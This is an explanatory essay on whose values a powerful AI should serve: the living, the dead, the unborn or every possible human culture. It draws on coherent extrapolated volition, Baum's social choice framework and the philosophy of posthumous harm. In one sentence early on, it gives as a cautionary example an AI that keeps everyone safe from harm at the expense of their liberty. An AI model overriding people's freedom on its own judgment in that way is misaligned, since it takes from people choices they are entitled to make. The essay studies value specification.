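# Whose values an AI should serve: people alive now, or all possible human cultures

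## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Suppose people build an AI that can shape the long-run future, and they want it to act on human values. Someone then has to decide whose values to use. The usual answer is those of everyone alive when the AI starts running. Some critics would add the dead, some would add people not yet born, and a few would add the people of cultures that could have existed but never did. The question draws on both AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and the political philosophy of who belongs in an electorate.

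Whose values an AI serves can change what it decides. In a hypothetical case, an AI must decide whether to let industry strip-mine the Moon. Among people now living, 60% want the mines and 40% want the Moon left as it is because they hold it sacred. Among everyone who has ever lived, including the living, 70% hold it sacred. The AI correctly identifies what each person wants and gives everyone an equal vote. It allows the mines if it counts only the living, but not if it counts everyone who has ever lived. No further fact about the Moon will settle which group to count, and a designer who never considers the question will still build an AI that counts one of them.

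### Why take an AI's aims from people at all

A designer could skip all this and write down a list of values. Such a list is the simplest kind of value specification, the term for any statement, rule or procedure that fixes an AI's aims.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, objected that any such list would leave out most of what people care about. He pictured human motivation as a sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …, with a term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology, though he granted that human minds don't really run on such a formula. If designers copy ten of those drives into an AI, probably with some errors, they still leave out U₁₁ through U₂₄₅, and the AI will ignore those completely. His example is a machine that keeps everyone safe from harm at the expense of their liberty.

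A list of values is also limited by the moral understanding of the people who wrote it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a reference site about alignment, gives the example of ancient Greeks writing the goals of a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. They would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Nobody today can be confident that their own list would look much better to people a thousand years from now. Another objection is fairness, since programmers, Yudkowsky wrote, "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else."

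In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute identified two more motives for taking an AI's values from society. Designers may want to avoid doing any ethics themselves, or they may expect a crowd to reach better answers than one person would. Baum pointed out that the second motive fits badly with the appeal to fairness, because "better" needs a standard. If the crowd's own views supply the standard, the claim is circular, and if the designer supplies it, the designer is again imposing a view on everyone else. Fairness and the incompleteness of lists are therefore safer reasons for taking values from people than the expectation that the crowd will be right.

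### Extrapolated volition

An AI could take its values from people in several ways. It could go by what they ask for, but a request can depend on a mistake about the facts. In Arbital's example, a friend asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. If there is only lemonade, the helpful thing is to bring that, on the guess that the friend would have asked for it had they known. If there is orange juice but it is poisonous, pouring a glass would follow the request literally but wouldn't help the friend.

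That guess is a small example of extrapolation. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. The juice case requires only more knowledge. Someone set on revenge might give up the idea after hearing a good argument about what revenge does to a civilization over time, and someone campaigning to ban green shoes might stop after realizing they were acting out of bitterness towards the people who wear them.

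Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence act on what people's extrapolated volitions agree on. His version also asks what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", so the AI has to model how people would influence one another as well as how they would think alone. Agreement is a matter of degree and isn't decided by majority vote. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also wanted the AI to need less consensus to prevent something than to steer everyone towards a particular future. Where people differ, the AI is supposed to leave them alone. In Arbital's example, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips because nearly everyone would object, but it shouldn't interfere with their choice of pizza toppings, since they might never agree on those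 however much they reflected.

All of this describes only a starting procedure. Once the AI has a fair approximation of what humanity wants, humanity can use that approximation to replace the procedure with something else. While writing the paper, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about degrees of consensus might belong to a later stage. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He didn't, but he presented CEV as provisional, and later writers sometimes treat it as a finished design. Arbital calls CEV far too hard a target for anyone's first advanced AI, and recommends that people agree on it now and attempt it later, after a more limited system has dealt with the immediate danger.

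The people whose volitions the AI extrapolates make up the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky defined it as "humanity's billions as they exist today". The problem of whom to include would arise even without CEV, because an AI that only sent out a questionnaire would also have to decide who should receive it.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum observed that any scheme for drawing an AI's values from a group involves three decisions. Standing concerns whose values count. Measurement concerns how to find out what those values are, whether by asking people, watching their behaviour or extrapolating. Aggregation concerns how to turn many people's values into one course of action, and the method used, such as a vote, a bargain or a division of resources, is called the aggregation rule. In the Moon case, measurement (no mistakes) and aggregation (one equal vote each) stayed fixed, and changing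 standing alone reversed the result.

Baum lists standing first without arguing for the order, but the order makes sense because we must decide whose values to measure before we can measure them, and measure them before we can aggregate them. Standing also gets the least attention of the three. By Baum's account, writing on AI ethics has mostly dealt with measurement, and social choice theory (the study of how groups turn individual views into collective decisions) has traditionally dealt with aggregation.

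Standing (whose values count) is easy to confuse with measurement (how to find out what those values are). A designer might leave out someone born 400 years from now because that person's wishes are very hard to discover. Baum treats this difficulty as a measurement problem, which seems right. Better evidence could remove that reason for exclusion, but not the view that the person's wishes don't count.

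Baum's best example of a decision about standing is how fast a self-driving car should go. Driving faster suits the people inside, while driving slower saves energy and suits nearly everyone else. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers program the car. Designing the car to learn its driving style from its occupants gives standing to them but not to everyone else who has to live with the pollution. A company could ship such a car without anyone there noticing that they had made an ethical decision. Baum holds that designers have to make all three decisions at the outset and can't leave them to the AI, a claim that defenders of CEV would partly dispute.

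### Who might count

The main candidates, from narrow to wide, are these.

1. The AI's makers, which could mean the programmers alone or everyone who contributed to the project. An engineer who builds an AI by herself and writes in her own ethics is, on Baum's definition, the only person with standing.
2. Everyone alive when the AI starts running. This is the standard base for CEV, and even here the edges need work. Baum raises the case of violent psychopaths, and that of children, noting that about a quarter of living people are under 15.
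3. Everyone who has lived, which adds the dead to the living.
4. Everyone who will live. Earth should stay habitable for something like a few billion years more, as Baum notes, so this group could be vastly larger than the present population.
5. Everyone who could have lived. This takes in every possible human culture, meaning every way of life and set of values that humans have had, will have or could have had under a different history. If a plague wiped out a people in the year 1400, the culture their descendants would have built by now belongs here and in none of the narrower sets.

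The third and fourth entries in the list are separate additions to the second, because somebody can favour counting future people but not the dead, or the reverse.

A commenter on Arbital's article gives several of these positions to imaginary claimants. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for all humans who have ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for the people of future generations. Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to people's current influence in the world. Carol's claim belongs under aggregation, since she can include everyone and still give most people very little weight. Granting standing to more people can therefore have almost no effect if their weights are small enough.

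A similar question arises for animals and AIs. Baum asks it about both, as well as about ecosystems and extraterrestrials, and Arbital discusses extending the base to mammals and to intelligent life throughout the universe. Those cases also raise problems about which beings have wishes at all. Which humans count is already a hard problem, and progress on it doesn't require settling the others.

### Having a say and being cared about

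The AI may still take account of people who are left out of the base. In the Moon example, suppose that only the living vote, and that 30 of the 60 who want mines would give them up out of respect for what their ancestors held sacred. The vote now goes 70 to 30 against the mines. The dead get what they wanted because enough living people cared about it.

In that version, the living are sources of values, meaning the AI counts their preferences directly. The dead are objects of concern, meaning they matter only as far as the living care about them. If respect for ancestors fades, the dead lose the Moon, because they have no votes of their own.

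CEV makes this division between the living and the unborn. Future people were a large part of its purpose, but they had no vote in the procedure. Yudkowsky wrote that he valued a future of "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives", which would seem to outweigh the six billion people of 2004 many times over. He still based the procedure on those six billion because, he argued, they "carry the seed complexity" from which the rest would grow.

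In Arbital's discussion of animals, if the people in the base bargain over the future, each with a limited share of influence, a person who wants animals protected may have to use some of that share to protect them. A being that is a source of values, rather than only an object of concern, has its own share. How well outsiders fare therefore depends on how much the insiders care about them, and Baum is pessimistic about this for future generations. He cites psychological research which typically finds that people value future events and future generations less than the present, and he expects an AI that takes its values only from the living to give the unborn little consideration. However, the research describes people as they are now, while CEV would use their views after extrapolation, which might or might not be kinder.

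Wanting the AI to count every possible human culture is different from wanting a diverse future. Suppose every possible culture got a say and all of them, after reflection, preferred the same way of life. Counting them all would then produce a uniform world, and someone who cared only about a fair count would have no complaint. Someone else might think that only living people should count, but also that a world with many ways of life is better than a world with one, even if nobody is happier or wiser for it. That person gives diversity final value, which is the value something has for its own sake, apart from what it leads to. Many people find both views attractive, but they need separate arguments because the first is about whose values count in the decision and the second is about the outcome.

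### How the question came up

The question is nearly as old as CEV. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper ends with questions from readers, the first of which is whether the AI would take "current and historical humans" as its data. He replied that he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind, but he did not address historical humans. By January 2013, people on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the discussion of CEV, were asking why the base should contain present humans and not past or future ones, but they reached no settled answer.

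Baum's paper was published online in 2017 and in a journal issue in 2020. He had searched for earlier discussions of CEV as a problem of social choice and found only a brief one, by Tarleton in 2010. He concluded that decisions such as whether to count future generations could matter more than whether to take an AI's values from society at all. Arbital's article, which is undated but includes an addition from 2023, has a section defending the choice of "existing humans" as the base.

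The widest and most recent proposal comes from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. By August 2025 he had suggested in an online comment that living people should first use CEV only to decide which beings, existing or not, count as human, and that the AI should then extrapolate the values of that entire class, which he called the reference class.

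## The case for counting only people alive now

The main arguments for counting only people alive now concern those who might otherwise fight over a superintelligence. All of them are alive, and they need a rule they can accept before any of them knows what it will produce. Someone can accept these arguments without thinking that the dead or the unborn matter less.

### A rule that rivals can accept in advance

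Suppose Alice and Bob each want a future AI to act on their own extrapolated volition, and Alice looks for allies. She will struggle to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that justice requires the AI to follow her instead of Bob. To support her, they would have to believe that her volition is more likely than Bob's to agree with theirs, and if they care about that agreement, they may as well ask the AI to extrapolate their volitions too. Arbital calls extrapolating everyone's volition the obvious Schelling point, meaning an option that people settle on without negotiation because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both head for the main station.

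Agreement is easier because nobody knows the result yet. Arbital compares this to a dispute between two physicists, one who believes the mass of the electron is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and one who believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's number, and both would consider a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ wrong by a factor of a thousand. They might still agree on an AI that weighs the evidence by the ordinary rules of probability, which will be easier before the AI gives an answer. In the same way, Alice, Bob and Carol can agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with an AI that doesn't exist yet, and can set up checks to hold them to it.

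Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting procedure, and he proposed a test for advice about it. Anyone may tell him what to do with the AI, but he deletes the adviser's own name from the advice before reading it, so someone who thinks they should own the world has nothing to recommend.

Yudkowsky tried the test on a hard case, a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to implement the Qur'an is useless, because he would never do it. The best advice they can give is to extrapolate the whole world, and they should then follow that advice themselves. Yudkowsky set aside projects that just want to take over the world and those too careless to doubt themselves, and he didn't know whether the rest would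 still have something to fight over.

The test rules out "only my people", but it doesn't single out the living. "Everyone who has ever lived" has nobody's name in it either. The case for stopping at the living therefore has to rest on simplicity, and here it is fairly strong. To count the dead, designers would have to decide when humanity began and how to model people who left no trace. To count the unborn, they would have to decide which of many possible futures to take them from. Living people are there to be found, and an outsider who reads the AI's instructions can check that each of them has one share. (A rule that counts heads does give people a motive to change who is alive, which is a serious objection from those who want a wider base.)

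Any addition to the base also encourages people to ask for others. If people who venerate their ancestors refuse to join without a share for the dead, people worried about the far future can hold out for the unborn, vegans can hold out for animals, and some believers will want God's wishes to outweigh everyone else's. No agreement could satisfy all of them. Under the living-only rule, each group gives up its favourite addition and gets the same concession from the others, which is probably the best thing about the rule.

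### Who can support the project or stop it

A designer who leaves out the dead and the unborn needs a reason that doesn't also justify leaving out most of the living. Arbital faces this problem when it considers whether to include mammals. One reason it gives for excluding them is that people could be wrong to give mammals a say, and building that mistake into the AI at the start might make it permanent. Another is that someone can care about an animal's welfare without liking its extrapolated wishes. The animals might outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals.

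But the people building the AI could raise the same two objections to including the rest of humanity, that doing so might be wrong and that the volitions of strangers might contain something horrible. Arbital accepts this, and then relies on politics to separate a stranger from a mouse. A stranger, unlike a mouse, can sponsor the project, allow it to go ahead, or get angry at people who seem to be taking over the world with no concern for fairness. Intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe also aren't here to protest.

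The dead are a good test of this reasoning because there is little reason to leave them out except that they can't object. Their wishes are less likely to be alien than those of animals or extraterrestrials, and some of them even helped, such as I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s. But if the AI leaves out the physicist Leo Szilard, Arbital points out, he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us." People not yet born and people from cultures that never existed can't rebuke anyone today either.

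Stated this bluntly, the argument sounds like permission to ignore anyone too weak to cause trouble, but a defender can reply that the unborn also benefit if the living accept the project. If many living people see it as a seizure of power, some will try to stop it and others will rush to build their own AI first. A rushed AI is more likely to kill everyone, which would also prevent future generations from existing. If the unborn could advise the designers, they might well tell them to keep the support of the living.

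However, living people might cooperate without having all of the influence. If they would tolerate a base that reserved a tenth of it for future people, the project would go ahead just as peacefully, and the danger of a fight would no longer be a reason to leave future people out. The argument works only to the extent that the living would resist sharing, and nobody has shown how strongly they would.

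### Sharing control without ranking lives

A bolder defence holds that standing does not depend on moral worth. On this view, each person really wants an AI that follows only her own values. If she cares about her neighbours, animals or her great-grandchildren, that concern is already among her values, and an AI that followed her alone would act on it. She agrees to share control because billions of other people want the same for themselves, and together they have enough power to ruin her plans. The extrapolation base is then the people she has to cooperate with to get a decent AI built.

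This gives defenders of the cooperative view an answer to people who find a human-only base unjust. *Moral alignment*, a post about an idea of Ronen Bar's, rejects aligning AI with human values. Defenders can reply that leaving cows out of the base doesn't mean cows are worthless. Nobody needs to make a deal with cows about AI, and many people in the base care what happens to them. The same is true of the dead and the unborn. The base can also change, and would include powerful AI systems if people came to depend on cooperating with them.

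People may not want only their own values to count, though. A mother may want her grown son to choose his own career, and she wouldn't be satisfied if a machine chose one she approved of. The defender can answer that an AI following her values would know this and leave the choice to him. That seems right, but the defender then concedes that people can have reasons to share control other than needing someone's help. The mother may feel the same way about people who are not yet born.

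Another worry is that the cooperative view includes people for a strange reason. Nearly everyone would call it unfair to count only Americans' values and hope that Americans will care enough about foreigners. The cooperative view also rules this out, but only because foreigners have governments, armies and computers of their own. If they lost those, the view would no longer rule it out, though most people would still think it unfair.

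Preventing a fight was one of several motives Yudkowsky had in 2004. He also called the proposal "just my attempt not to be a jerk." These two motives usually lead to the same choice, but they can lead to different ones when someone is alive but has no means of helping or hindering the project.

### Living people who have no power

Six-month-olds, uncontacted tribes that have never heard of computers, and cryonics patients can't vote for or against an AI project. Cryonics patients are people whose bodies or brains were frozen after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. Arbital would include all three groups in the base, provided the cryonics patients can in fact be retrieved, and gives four reasons. The strength of these reasons matters for everyone else too, since a reason good enough to include a powerless infant might also justify including someone who isn't alive.

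The first reason is that ignoring powerless living people seems much more like being a jerk than ignoring powerless dead people. Many readers will share that feeling, but it is a moral judgment, so a defender who has just said that standing has nothing to do with moral worth can't easily use it. It also compares the living only with the dead. It's much less clear whether ignoring a tribe in a remote forest is worse than ignoring everyone who will live in the next thousand years.

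Arbital also notes that powerless living people will be present in the future that the AI shapes. So will people who aren't born yet. A baby born the day before the AI starts running and a baby born the day after will both spend their whole lives in the world it makes, and neither can do anything about it now. If being present in that future earns the first baby a place in the base, it earns the second one a place too, so this reason supports a base that includes more than the people alive now.

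A baby's relatives might take offence if the AI left the baby out, and this reason for including it fits the cooperative view, since parents can make trouble. The reason works less well for an uncontacted tribe, whose relatives have no more power than the tribe does. It would also apply to the dead, some of whose relatives would be deeply offended if they were left out. And if the baby gets a share only to please its parents, then its own claim plays no part in why it is included.

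The last and strongest reason is that including everyone alive keeps the boundary simple. Counting only living people who could affect the project would start an argument about how much power is enough. Someone would have to decide whether children, prisoners, people with severe dementia, and the very poor qualify. People near the cut-off would have cause to fear that the next revision would exclude them, and so would have reason to oppose the whole scheme. They are safer if the boundary also includes people who have no power to object.

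Powerless people alive today are included mainly because making exceptions is dangerous, and partly out of ordinary decency. Arguments about who could block the project, or whose cooperation it needs, would not be enough to include them. This weakens the case for excluding the dead and the unborn. A defender of counting only the living can't exclude them just for lacking power, because the group already includes millions of people who have none. The defender has to argue that "everyone alive" is a simpler line than any wider one. That may be true, but it is a practical argument, and a clear enough definition of a wider group could weaken it.

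Including the powerless in the base also leaves open what the AI would learn from them. Yudkowsky discussed this using Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Fred would need years of education before he could say what a superintelligence's code should look like, and the AI he wrote would probably depend on his experiences along the way. But even if he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, he wouldn't want anyone to turn the whole solar system into paperclips. Since CEV requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, even people who know nothing about AI can contribute to what it rules out.

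Infants are a harder case because an infant whose wishes were extrapolated on their own might never want to grow up. The expectation that babies will become adults comes from genes and parents and isn't in the baby's mind. Yudkowsky therefore preferred to extrapolate the whole population jointly, so that most people could insist that babies get the chance to grow up. He admitted that a later civilization might think this wrong. On his account, an infant is formally included in the base but gets most of its protection from the adults who care about it, which puts it in a position similar to that of someone who will be born next year.

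### Equal shares and unequal power

"Everyone alive" is a decision about who counts, and CEV's defenders usually add that everyone should count equally. Equal weight for each living person is one scheme among many, and people can argue for the others. The commenter on Arbital's article who invented the rival claims of Carol, Dennis and Evelyn denied that any scheme stands out enough to settle the matter.

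The commenter also said that equal weights don't suit the purpose their defenders give for them. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they would gain nothing by breaking away. Equal shares take influence from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people whose cooperation the project needs most.

A country could have a strong incentive to race to build the first superintelligence. Suppose it has 1% of the world's people and a 20% chance of winning. If it cooperates, equal weights give it 1% of the influence. If it races, its expected share is 20% multiplied by the chance that the race doesn't destroy everyone, so cooperation is the better choice only if the chance of destruction is above 95%.

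This calculation assumes that twenty times as much influence is worth twenty times as much to the country. Defenders can reasonably deny that, because a superintelligence might make the world so rich that 1% of it would give everyone in the country all they could want. The commenter accepted this for people who just want happy, normal lives, but pointed out that many people also care about what happens in the wider world. People with such wishes compete for resources however rich everyone becomes. In the Moon case, a second Moon wouldn't satisfy the people who hold this one sacred.

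The commenter also doubted that not being a jerk leads to equal shares. Suppose someone becomes dictator of the world tomorrow and wants to behave decently. They could divide all resources equally among the living or leave everyone with what they already have, and people would have fair complaints about either choice.

A short reply to the commenter said that it would not satisfy them and pointed to two new sections of the article. One covers the possibility that 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would accept a world in which people could create artificial persons and enslave them. It suggests giving the project's contributors a limited veto. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's volition, then that of the contributors alone, weighted by how much they contributed. The extrapolated contributors could approve or reject the first result but not edit it. If they rejected it, the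 AI would try again with everyone, but discard the parts of people's volitions that would act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that result too, the AI would shut down.

The veto protects contributors from an outcome they would find horrifying, but it doesn't give them more influence over outcomes they merely dislike. It therefore gives a reason to join to a researcher who fears slavery, but not to an investor who wants 20% of the influence. The veto also departs from equality, which suggests that defenders of the living-only base find the objection partly persuasive themselves.

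A more sceptical version holds that no equal agreement will happen. If people bargain over a superintelligence, the bargainers will probably be heads of state, the staff of AI companies and a few other powerful people, and they'll probably improvise some division among themselves. It is hard to name a past negotiation that weighted everyone in the world equally, and most democracies don't weight even their own citizens' preferences equally. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that the proposal will almost certainly never be carried out, because power politics, economics and Darwinian selection, rather than moral philosophers, decide what happens in the real world.

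Defenders can reply that the danger from powerful people is why everyone else needs a simple rule to unite behind. People who would lose from a private deal can all demand equal shares, but they would struggle to agree on a complicated formula. Any tolerable division is also far better than a war over the AI, and the differences between tolerable divisions are small by comparison, so even someone who would prefer other weights should probably accept equal ones. And "one person, one vote" is already familiar in much of the world, so applying it to an AI's values wouldn't need a new idea.

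Sceptics of the comparison with voting answer that governments may have shared power with their citizens partly because they needed their work and ideas, and AI could remove that need. No country holds a referendum on whether to launch its nuclear weapons. That decision may allow only minutes, while people could take months or years to decide an AI's values if no race forced them to hurry, but whether they get that time depends on the people who already hold power.

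The sceptics predict that equal shares won't happen, but that doesn't show that people should stop asking for them. The prediction is a bigger problem for the cooperative view, which derives standing from power. If a person gets a say because others need her cooperation, then someone whose cooperation matters more should presumably get more of a say. The cooperative view can explain why the living count and the dead don't, but to explain why a farmer and a president should count the same, defenders have to go back to fairness or to the value of a simple rule.

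Equality isn't enough to make a bargain safe, either. In Nick Bostrom's original version of a parliamentary model, in which many parties negotiate over a decision, each party has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives parties who want to harm the others a bargaining advantage, even if they are few. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone but themselves. Count heaven as +1, hell as −100 and an empty future as 0. Even if every other possible dictator would create heaven, the expected value for everyone else if talks fail is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would prefer an empty future to failed talks, so the 1% can demand the entire future in exchange for leaving them alone. According to a note added to Arbital in 2023, this is reason enough to reject random dictatorship as the starting point for negotiation.

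If no one agrees on a rule for whose values count, developers, customers and regulators will still decide what AI systems aim for. Nearly all of that influence belongs to a small fraction of living people. The dead and the unborn would gain nothing from this, and most living people would lose the equal share that the usual proposal offers them. Someone who wants to count many more people than the living may therefore still prefer counting the living equally to having no agreement, especially if they expect the living to include others later.

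## The case for counting people who have died

Someone can have a stake in a decision without being able to complain about it. So although defenders of counting only the living can say that the dead won't object, which may help to keep the peace, the dead could still have something at stake. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether they do, mostly by thinking about wills, graves and broken promises.

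### Whether anything can still be bad for the dead

Suppose Zed wants his family to cremate him, but they bury him instead. Zed no longer exists (the philosophers in this debate assume there is no afterlife), so he will never find out. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, explains that whether the burial is bad for Zed depends partly on what makes things bad for people. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain ultimately matter, so for them nothing that happens after Zed's death can be bad for him. But if it is bad for people not to get what they want, the burial is bad for Zed.

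Supporters of CEV are closer to the second view, since they would count a living person's wishes even about places that person will never visit and times after the person's death. So they can't dismiss the dead just because the dead feel nothing.

The usual argument for posthumous harm starts with a living person. Thomas Nagel imagined a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. He never learns of it or suffers from it, yet many people would call it a misfortune for him. If something can be bad for a person without changing his experience, then the fact that the dead experience nothing doesn't show that nothing can be bad for them.

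But Zed, unlike the betrayed man, doesn't exist. Many philosophers hold that something can be bad for a person at a given time only if that person exists then. *The interests of the dead* quotes Ernest Partridge, who thought it absurd to say "We owe X to P, and there is no P."

Joel Feinberg first argued that some interests survive a person's death, as the debts and claims of an estate do, and that later events harm these interests. By 1984 he had given this up because it sounded "as if each interest were a little person in its own right." He argued instead, as George Pitcher also did that year, that the victim is the person who was once alive. According to Hauskeller (2017), Pitcher counted an event as a misfortune for someone when it goes against one of their more important desires or interests. Suppose a mother wants her child to have a happy upbringing even if she isn't there to provide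 it. She dies, and the child then catches a devastating illness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes Pitcher's view, the mother was worse off while she was alive and had that wish, because it was already true that it would not be fulfilled.

This can sound like time travel. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* compares it to reaching back decades and hitting one's great-grandfather on the nose. Heathwood thinks this objection fails, and gives the example of Mia, a smoker who announces that today's cigarette is her last. If she smokes another in five years, then today's wasn't her last, but the later cigarette doesn't cause anything to happen today. It only settles whether her announcement was true. In the same way, Zed's burial settles whether he got what he wanted.

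Even so, a wish can fail without leaving anyone worse off. Derek Parfit described meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. It is hard to believe that the recovery made Parfit's own life go better. A common response is to count only people's wishes about their own lives. Zed's wish about his body would pass that test, but a dead woman's wish about how the Moon should look a thousand years later might not. Mark Overvold proposed a stricter test that excludes everything after a person's death. Heathwood concludes that it is difficult to know whether posthumous harm is real.

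If people had a say only over decisions that would harm them, the dead would have a claim over their graves and unfinished work but little else, because a superintelligence would mostly decide matters remote from their own lives. Defenders of counting the dead reply, with good reason, that the living would get a say over distant galaxies that have nothing to do with their own lives either, so the right to a say can't depend on whether a decision would harm the person who has it.

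Luper argues that the dead have moral standing because people can still advance or hinder their interests. If so, the living owe something directly to the dead. But that wouldn't make the dead a source of values for an AI, because it could respect a dead woman's interests without considering her views on other matters.

### Wishes that outlast the people who had them

Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son had decided to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If the son no longer wants to ride when he turns fifty, hardly anyone would think that his family should make him, or that he misses anything by not riding. People routinely ignore wishes they used to have. A dead person's wishes are also past wishes, so it isn't obvious why anyone should act on them.

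Parfit answered that some wishes are conditional on their own persistence. A woman who plans to go for a walk this evening usually means that she'll go if she still feels like it. If she doesn't, the wish has lapsed, and staying at home doesn't thwart it. Other wishes are meant to hold even if the person stops having them. Zed's wish to be cremated must be one of these, because he knows he won't want anything once he is dead. Wishes for one's own later enjoyment usually lapse when a person changes or dies, while wishes about burial, children or a life's work usually don't.

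This rules out many dead people's wishes, but it doesn't show that the rest are binding. Suppose the boy had insisted at six that he must ride the roller coaster at fifty even if he no longer wanted to. His family could still ignore that wish. Heathwood uses the case of a boy who loses the wish because he hits his head to answer the objection that the first boy changed his mind, whereas Zed only died. The boy who hits his head hasn't changed his mind either, and it still seems fine not to take him on the ride.

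Another possibility is that thwarting an old wish does harm the person, but the harm is in the past, and people rightly care less about past harms. Parfit imagined waking in hospital unsure whether he had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people would hope they had the ten-hour operation yesterday. Caring less about past harms explains why the fifty-year-old can skip the ride, but it may also imply that harms to the dead, though real, give nobody a reason to act now.

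The philosopher Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, asks what happens if past wishes count as much as present ones of the same strength. In one example, Tom has inherited his childhood home and doesn't care whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now mildly favours one. If only strength matters, Tom should keep the house because of a wish she no longer has. In a more extreme example, someone must choose which of two worlds will continue. One contains people having the experiences they want. The other has no people left, but everything in it is as its dead inhabitants wanted. If those inhabitants' wishes were strong enough in total, the rule would favour the empty world.

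Rønnow-Rasmussen finds both results hard to accept, but he doesn't find the alternatives much better. A rule that counts only wishes whose fulfilment brings pleasure would exclude the dead, but it would also ignore a living father's wish that his daughters be happy whether or not he ever hears about it. He also can't find a principle that justifies giving old wishes less weight, though doing so sounds sensible. The lack of a principle is a serious problem for a utilitarian, who needs the weights to measure how much good each satisfied wish does. It is less serious for people designing an AI, who could choose a discount as a practical compromise, much as countries choose a voting age.

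Extrapolating the wishes of the dead can conflict with carrying them out. Suppose a medieval merchant left money for monks to pray for his soul forever. He meant the wish to hold regardless, but an AI might find that he would drop it if he knew more. Extrapolation can also give people opinions they never had. A Bronze Age farmer had no view on strip-mining the Moon. An AI might work out what she would have thought, but ignoring that opinion would not thwart any wish she had. The arguments about posthumous interests therefore support carrying out what the dead wanted to happen after their deaths much better than they support giving them a vote on everything. The living also have few opinions about most of what a superintelligence will decide, but its decisions will affect them.

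### Debts and promises

The living owe a great deal to earlier generations, who cleared the fields, worked out the mathematics and wrote the books that today's AI systems learn from. Even Arbital grants that some of the dead contributed. If contributing to a project earns someone a say in it, death seems a poor reason to take that say away.

The best reply is that people can repay a debt in many ways, and a share of control over the future is an unusual one. A hospital can name a ward after a donor without letting her will decide who gets treatment. Contribution is also a poor basis for counting all of the dead, since it would give a great inventor far more weight than a shepherd and might give none to a baby who died at birth. It works best for people who were forced to contribute and received nothing for it, such as slaves. Heathwood suggests that if people can benefit the dead, they might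 have a duty to compensate them for mistreatment. But we might owe dead slaves a world without slavery, which most living people already want.

Promises give the dead a more specific claim. Nagel called breaking a deathbed promise "an injury to the dead man." Barbara Baum Levenbook notes that people more readily accept that the dead can be wronged than that they can be harmed. Some philosophers infer from this that the dead can be harmed, because harm is the most natural explanation of the wrong. Heathwood replies that breaking the promise might instead wrong the dead person by violating their rights, without making their life go any worse. Sceptics who deny that the dead can be harmed can also accept that wronging them requires harming them, and conclude that nobody can wrong the dead.

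People could also keep promises to the dead only for the sake of the living. A commenter on *what we owe the past*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that societies probably run more smoothly when people can expect others to make some effort for their wishes after they die. On this account, courts enforce wills to reassure living people that their own wills will be followed. This is plausible for wills, but it gives little reason to honour the wishes of a forgotten people, because doing so would reassure nobody.

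The larger difficulty is that nobody promised the dead a say in an AI's values. A promise binds people only to what they promised, so an AI that respected promises to the dead would honour particular wills, trusts and treaties but could ignore everyone else who has died. The exception is people alive now who die before the AI starts running. If governments promised today to count everyone living, and the AI started running in twenty years, the many people who died in between would have a much better claim than a Roman would, and a base fixed at the date of the promise would include them.

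### What the numbers do

The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, of whom about 8 billion were alive and 109 billion were dead. If 60% of the living hold a view and 20% of the dead held it, the view has 4.8 billion living supporters and 21.8 billion dead ones. This majority view among the living would then have the support of only about 23% of everyone ever born.

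Support for a view among everyone ever born is *d* + *s*(*l* − *d*), where *l* is support among the living, *d* is support among the dead, and *s* is the living share of everyone ever born. Since *s* is only about 7%, overall support is always close to support among the dead. Even a view held by every living person would need support from about 46% of the dead to reach a majority.

The estimate of 117 billion is very rough. PRB notes that no population data exist for more than 99% of human history, and it starts its calculation with two people in 190,000 BCE. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* applied two methods to the same older data and got about 93 billion with one and more than 140 billion with the other. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a personal project and so a weaker source, puts the figure at 66 billion. It mainly objects that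 PRB assumes a life expectancy of 10 to 12 years for most of human history, when almost no documented population has stayed below 20 for long. The objection is reasonable, because a population with shorter lives needs more births to keep going. But the choice of estimate barely affects the vote, since the view in the example gets between 22% and 25% on all of these figures.

It matters more whether each dead person should count as much as each living one. If the dead count because they were people with wishes, then a woman who died in 1200 has the same claim as a man who died last week, and it's hard to see why either should have a smaller claim than someone alive today. Counting them for less would need a stronger reason than how long ago they died.

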